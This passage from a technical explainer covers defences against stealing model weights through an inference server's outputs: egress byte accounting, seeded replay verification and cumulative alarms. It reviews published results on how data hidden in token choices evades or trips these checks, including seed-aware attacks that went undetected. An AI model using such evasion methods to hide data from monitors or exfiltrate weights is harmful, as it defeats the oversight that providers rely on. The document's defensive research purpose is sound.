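If neither is enough, the vendor could write a diagnostic program for the provider to test, sign and run inside the boundary. The vendor could also send a vetted engineer to work on site and leave with only a reviewed report. Both options take time to arrange, and during an outage the provider would be under pressure to send the dump instead, so it should agree on them with the vendor before buying the hardware.

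## Checking that the bytes sent match the tokens generated

An output cap limits how fast data can leave, but it doesn't show whether that data was legitimate. A provider can check by comparing the number of bytes that crossed the boundary with the number the day's answers should have required. It can also rerun some requests to see whether the model would have given those answers.

### One day's accounts

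The byte comparison starts from a simple sum:

expected egress = generated tokens × bytes per token + framing + permitted telemetry

Framing is everything that record formats and network protocols add around the tokens. Suppose the example server sends its answers through the gateway described earlier, in 35-byte records that hold ten tokens each. The billing records for one day show 1.7 billion tokens in 3.4 million answers.

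| Item | Arithmetic | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Token numbers | 1.7 billion × 3 bytes | 5,100 MB |
| Request numbers and finish reasons | 170 million records × 5 bytes | 850 MB |
| Empty places in each answer's last record | 3.4 million × 4.5 places × 3.5 bytes | 54 MB |
| Ethernet framing | 4.3 million packets × 18 bytes | 77 MB |
| Telemetry | 1,075 bytes a second × 86,400 seconds | 93 MB |
| Expected total | | 6,174 MB |

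If the counter on the outgoing fiber shows 6,600 MB, 426 MB need an explanation. Some users may have closed the page before their answers were complete, and the provider didn't charge them. If they had already received 28 million tokens, that accounts for 99 MB. Perhaps a software update also made the server send a record every five tokens during the last hour of the day. The half-empty records would add 255 MB, leaving 72 MB unexplained.

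The gateway's one-way link never resends a packet, but a service that uses TCP has to allow for retransmission. If the network lost one packet in 200, resending the lost packets would add about 31 MB of traffic.

The remaining 72 MB is just over 1 percent of the expected total. At that rate, stealing a 3 TB model would take 114 years through one server but 42 days through 1,000 servers.

Adding up the remainders across the fleet makes such a leak easier to spot, because random errors partly cancel. If each server's total were typically off by 30 MB in either direction, the total for 1,000 servers would be off by about 950 MB, while a leak of 72 MB from each would add 72 GB. Systematic errors, such as a wrong header size in the formula, don't cancel, so engineers have to find and correct them.

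### Where the token count comes from

The token count can't come from the host, because an attacker who controls the host could account for the 72 MB by reporting 20 million tokens that the model never generated. The gateway can count the tokens it sends, and the release server outside the boundary can count them again. Billing records are reliable only if the provider compiles them from one of these counts, not from a usage figure that the host attaches to each answer.

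The token count must also exclude hidden reasoning that is never sent out, even if the provider bills for it. If hidden reasoning made up half the billed tokens, including it would overstate the day's expected traffic by about 3 GB, and a thief could send that much data without pushing traffic above the expected total.

If the gateway rebuilds every message, the host can't add bytes of its own, so unexplained extra bytes suggest a fault or break-in at the gateway, or another machine on the link. In a service that streams ordinary web responses, the comparison can also expose extra headers or files from the host, but it can't detect data hidden within real answers.

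### Running a request again with the same seed

Rinberg and colleagues propose looking for such hidden data by replaying requests on a separate verification server. The provider logs each prompt, its answer, the model version and the random seed. The verification server picks records at random and checks whether an honest server would have chosen the same tokens.

vLLM, the serving program used in their tests, chooses a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. In the earlier example about the capital of France, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.80, "The" 0.15 and "Lyon" 0.05. The table uses the logarithms of these probabilities as scores and adds illustrative random numbers from two different seeds.

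| Token | Score | Seed A | Total with A | Seed B | Total with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | −0.22 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| The | −1.90 | 1.10 | −0.80 | 2.17 | 0.27 |
| Lyon | −3.00 | 2.40 | −0.60 | −0.40 | −3.40 |

"Paris" wins with either seed. A verifier that knows the seed can generate the same random numbers, so it should also pick "Paris".

In practice, the two machines sometimes disagree because they add the same numbers in a different order and round the results, which produces tiny numerical differences. These differences can also disrupt arithmetic decoding. With seed B, "Paris" leads by only 0.01, so a tiny difference could make an honest server choose "The". With seed A, rounding is very unlikely to overcome the lead of 0.68 over "Lyon", so an answer of "Lyon" would be suspicious.

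Rinberg and colleagues measured this variation by sending one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed. They arranged the answers in a tree that branched wherever two answers diverged. About 95 percent of the points in the tree had a single continuation. With Llama 3.1 8B on their own machines, the figure was 99.8 percent. Even without tampering, answers from a busy commercial service may therefore vary more than those in a laboratory test.

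The verifier reads the prompt and the original answer together in a single prefill pass, which gives the scores at every position. For each token, it then estimates how likely an honest server was to choose it, given the seed and normal rounding. The verifier doesn't generate a new answer because one early difference could change everything after it.

A token whose likelihood is above a set threshold counts as safe. This test alone is imperfect, since about 0.1 percent of honest tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion weights, received the worst possible score. The researchers therefore also check how the model ranked the token before adding random numbers. A token below the threshold counts as suspicious if it ranked near the top and dangerous if it ranked further down.

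### The main result and two inconsistencies

Rinberg and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how much a thief could hide, without testing a particular attack. If the verifier would accept any of k tokens at some position, the thief's choice among them can carry at most log₂ k bits, which is zero when only one token is acceptable. They averaged this limit over honest answers and compared it with the roughly 17 bits that a completely free choice of token could carry.

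The experiments used 500 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chats, and answers of up to 500 tokens. The models were Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check left less than 0.5 percent of the channel usable, so theft would take more than 200 times as long. The check performed slightly worse on prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens.

The paper gives two figures for the false-positive rate, the share of honest tokens that the check wrongly flags. The rate is below 10⁻², or 1 percent, in the abstract, but 10⁻² percent, a hundred times lower, in the list of contributions. The paper probably means the lower figure, because its charts give the rate in percent. If errors were independent, a rate of 1 percent would flag at least one token in 99 percent of honest 500-token answers, compared with 5 percent of answers at the lower rate. Even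 at the lower rate, checking every answer from the illustrative server would wrongly flag about 170,000 answers a day.

The paper is also inconsistent about the amount of traffic. It says that a service sending "1000Gb" a day could leak a 1 TB model in about one day without verification, or more than 200 days with it. "Gb" normally means gigabits, and 1,000 gigabits is 125 GB, so the leak would take eight days without verification. The stated times fit only if "Gb" means gigabytes here.

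As calculated earlier, an attacker who replaced every answer from one server with disguised weights would need 27 months to steal a 3 TB model. A 200-fold slowdown would raise that to 450 years. With 1,000 servers, the same slowdown would raise the time from 20 hours to about five and a half months, or 16 days if the attacker needed only a tenth of the data. The operator of a large fleet would have more time to respond, but theft would still be possible.

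### Detecting faulty or altered models

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, concurrently developed the same scoring method to check whether a provider runs the model it advertises. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,000 prompts. When the provider and the verifier used the same seed, more than 98 percent of their tokens matched.

The Token-DiFR method could detect from 300 tokens whether a provider had reduced the model's weights to 4 bits. Its AUC was above 0.999, meaning that a batch from the altered model almost always looked more suspicious than an honest batch. Near-perfect detection with false alarms below 1 percent took about 1,000 tokens. A smaller change, storing the KV cache at lower precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

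The results were weaker when the verifier had to allow for different types of GPU. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard score couldn't detect a slight increase in the randomness of the model's choices, even with 10,000 tokens. Detection became reliable again when the provider and verifier used the same hardware and software. Running the model in Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM caused differences about as large as lowering the precision of the cache.

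Karvonen and colleagues also checked five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each service for the most probable token every time, so they didn't need a seed. Groq's answers were close to those of the reference model. Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, probably in large part because both used an older prompt format. A provider that checks its own servers could get similar false alarms if the verifier's settings were out of date.

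A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compact fingerprints of the model's internal numbers. It detected the 4-bit weights from two tokens, but it doesn't suit the search for stolen data. The fingerprints can't show whether the model chose a text or only processed it, so a thief could write any answer and then compute valid fingerprints for it. In the hardest test, near-perfect detection of the lower-precision cache also needed 30 bytes of fingerprints per token, more than seven times the size of the text. If the verifier were outside the boundary, those bytes would count toward the output cap.

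### A 2026 test against simulated attacks

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested verification against simulated attacks and found that a simple alarm did badly. They set it to go off at the first dangerous token, using the threshold that Rinberg and colleagues recommend. It went off in at least 98 percent of sequences of 250 honest answers, and it missed every attack by a thief who didn't know the seed.

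The false alarms are consistent with the earlier paper. The 250 honest answers together contained about 50,000 to 110,000 tokens, so even a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent would flag five to 11 tokens. Rinberg and colleagues also left each provider to decide how to combine flagged tokens and when to raise an alarm.

The missed attacks are more serious because they carried an estimated 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, or 0.6 to 1.1 percent of the channel, which is above the 0.5 percent limit. The simple alarm did not catch them because their tokens counted only as suspicious. The limit comes from honest answers, in which fewer than 0.5 percent of tokens were suspicious. It therefore applies to an attacker only if the provider also reacts when suspicious tokens become too common.

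Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues propose an alarm that gathers evidence over many answers. It first learns how often honest answers contain a mismatch too large for rounding to explain easily. It then keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by

1 + λ × (A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious estimate of the honest rate, and λ controls the size of the change. If q is 0.2 and λ is 1, a mismatch multiplies the score by 1.8 and its absence multiplies it by 0.8. For honest traffic, these changes average out to a factor of 1. If half the answers contain a mismatch, the score typically passes 200 after about 29 answers.

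The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. A fair game that starts at 1 has at most a one in 200 chance, or 0.5 percent, of ever reaching 200, however long it lasts. The researchers allow another 0.5 percent for errors in estimating q, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent. The full method averages seven such scores, each for a different size of mismatch, and adjusts λ as it goes. The guarantee holds only while honest traffic resembles the traffic used to estimate q, so a provider would have to remeasure the honest rate after a change in hardware, software or the mix of prompts.

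The new alarm never went off on honest answers in the test. The table shows its performance on 1,000 sequences of up to 250 answers for each model. For the attacker who knew the seed, the table gives the result at the highest theft rate tested.

| Model | Honest tokens that differed | Honest answers with a difference | Median answers to detect an attacker without the seed | Sequences in which it detected an attacker with the seed |
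|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.40% | 41% | 6 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87% | 10 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79% | 9 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 75% | 14 | 0% |

An attacker who knows the seed can make stolen data look more like ordinary rounding differences. This disguise worked best on OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the two models with the most rounding differences when there was no attack. Both use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a small rounding difference may send a token to different experts. Four models are too few to show that this design is the cause.

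The undetected attack on Qwen3-30B-A3B leaked about 0.03 bits per token, within the 0.5 percent limit. At that rate, 1,000 of the illustrative servers would take 15 months to leak a 3 TB model, or about six weeks to leak a copy one-tenth as large. A 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 17 answers. A longer test might have caught some of these attacks, since the illustrative server completes 250 answers in about six seconds. The simulated accomplice also needed log-probabilities, which many of the newest commercial models no longer return, though the researchers say a slower attack could work without them.

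These results are not an independent replication. Keri Warr of Anthropic coauthored all three papers, and most of the testing used open models on the researchers' own systems.

### Cost and sampling

Replaying every request would take a lot of compute for a service with long prompts. Prefill is three to ten times as fast as decode, so a request with a 4,500-token prompt and a 500-token answer takes as much compute as prefilling 6,000 to 9,500 tokens. Replaying it takes as much as prefilling 5,000 tokens. Checking every answer would therefore add roughly 50 to 80 percent to the service's compute, while checking one in 100 would add less than 1 percent.

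Mathematical proofs of correct computation could replace the replay, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 44 minutes to prove the computation of a single token from a model with seven billion weights.

A small sample can be enough because the number of answers to check depends on the share that contains stolen data, not on the total traffic. If a share p of all answers is affected, the chance that a random sample of n answers includes at least one of them is

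1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 percent of answers contain stolen data, a sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including one. But one answer may not provide enough evidence. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that the provider must sample 12,460 answers, or 0.4 percent of the illustrative server's daily output, to have a 99 percent chance of including 100 affected ones.

A thief can reduce the chance of discovery by hiding stolen data in fewer answers. If only one answer in 10,000 contains stolen data, the provider has to check about 46,000 answers for a 99 percent chance of finding one. Using fewer answers also slows the theft, because each answer can carry only a limited amount of data.

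Sampling also delays detection. If an alarm needs 14 checked answers and the provider checks one in 10,000, the server will have sent about 140,000 answers, or about an hour's output, before the alarm goes off. The provider could instead hold every answer until it passes the check and regenerate the ones that fail. This would prevent flagged answers from leaving, but users would have to wait, and the provider would have to replay every answer in full.

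### What has to remain trustworthy

Verification works only if the attacker on the host can't also control the check. Rinberg and colleagues make five main assumptions:

| Assumption | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| The verification server runs the correct code | It could approve altered answers |
| The log contains every message exactly as sent | The host could log an honest answer and send a different one |
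| The attacker can't predict which answers the provider will check | The thief could use only the others |
| The verification server can't leak data | The thief could steal its copy of the weights |
| The attacker can't influence the random choices | Altered answers could look honest |

In the data center described earlier, the intake server could choose the seed and record the prompt, and the gateway could record the tokens it sends, so the host couldn't falsify the log. The gateway also accepts only answers to open requests, which meets the paper's recommendation that every outgoing message match an incoming one.

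The paper's threat model lets an outside accomplice choose the random seed, but an appendix says the attacker must not be able to choose or influence it. The provider should follow the stricter rule and refuse seeds from customers, who would then lose a way to make results more repeatable. Keeping the seed from the host is harder because ordinary serving software uses it to choose tokens, so a separate machine or protected program would have to handle the random choices.

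A dishonest verifier could approve everything. To catch this, the provider could use two verifiers run by different teams and secretly add altered answers to the sample. A verifier that approved the planted answers would be exposed, although one that could recognize its accomplice's answers could still approve those. The verifier's own output needs a strict cap, which can be low. If it checks one answer in 100 and returns a one-byte result, it sends less than half a byte a second for each inference server.

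The verifier reads the same prompts as the host. If both run the same software, a prompt that exploits a flaw in it could take over both. Using different software would reduce this risk, but the Hugging Face results suggest that it could also cause more mismatches even without tampering, making theft harder to detect.

### Features and models not yet tested

Neither of the 2025 papers tested speculative decoding, a common way to speed up answers. A small model proposes several tokens, and the large model accepts or replaces them. To repeat this process, the verifier may need a record of which tokens the large model accepted, and that record would come from the untrusted host. Some versions accept any sufficiently likely token, which leaves more room to hide data.

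The scores also apply only to tokens. Log-probabilities and embeddings are numbers whose last digits can differ between uncompromised machines, so a provider would have to round them or develop a separate test. Image and audio models that don't sample tokens using a seed would need their own methods. Even for text, the verifier needs any hidden reasoning that came before the answer, because the answer's tokens depend on it. A service that deletes requests immediately, such as Apple's Private Cloud Compute, would have to replay them before deleting them.

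The largest model in these tests has about 32 billion weights, which take up 64 GB at two bytes each. A 3 TB model is almost 50 times larger and runs across many machines, which may introduce more rounding differences. But size alone doesn't predict noise, since Qwen3-32B had fewer differing tokens than the much smaller OLMoE-1B-7B.

A provider could reduce the noise by using software that always performs additions in the same order. Karvonen and colleagues note that this can make results identical if the model, software and GPU type stay the same. The verifier could then treat any mismatch as a fault or an attack. A company with several GPU types would need a matching verifier for each, or would have to keep allowing for differences.
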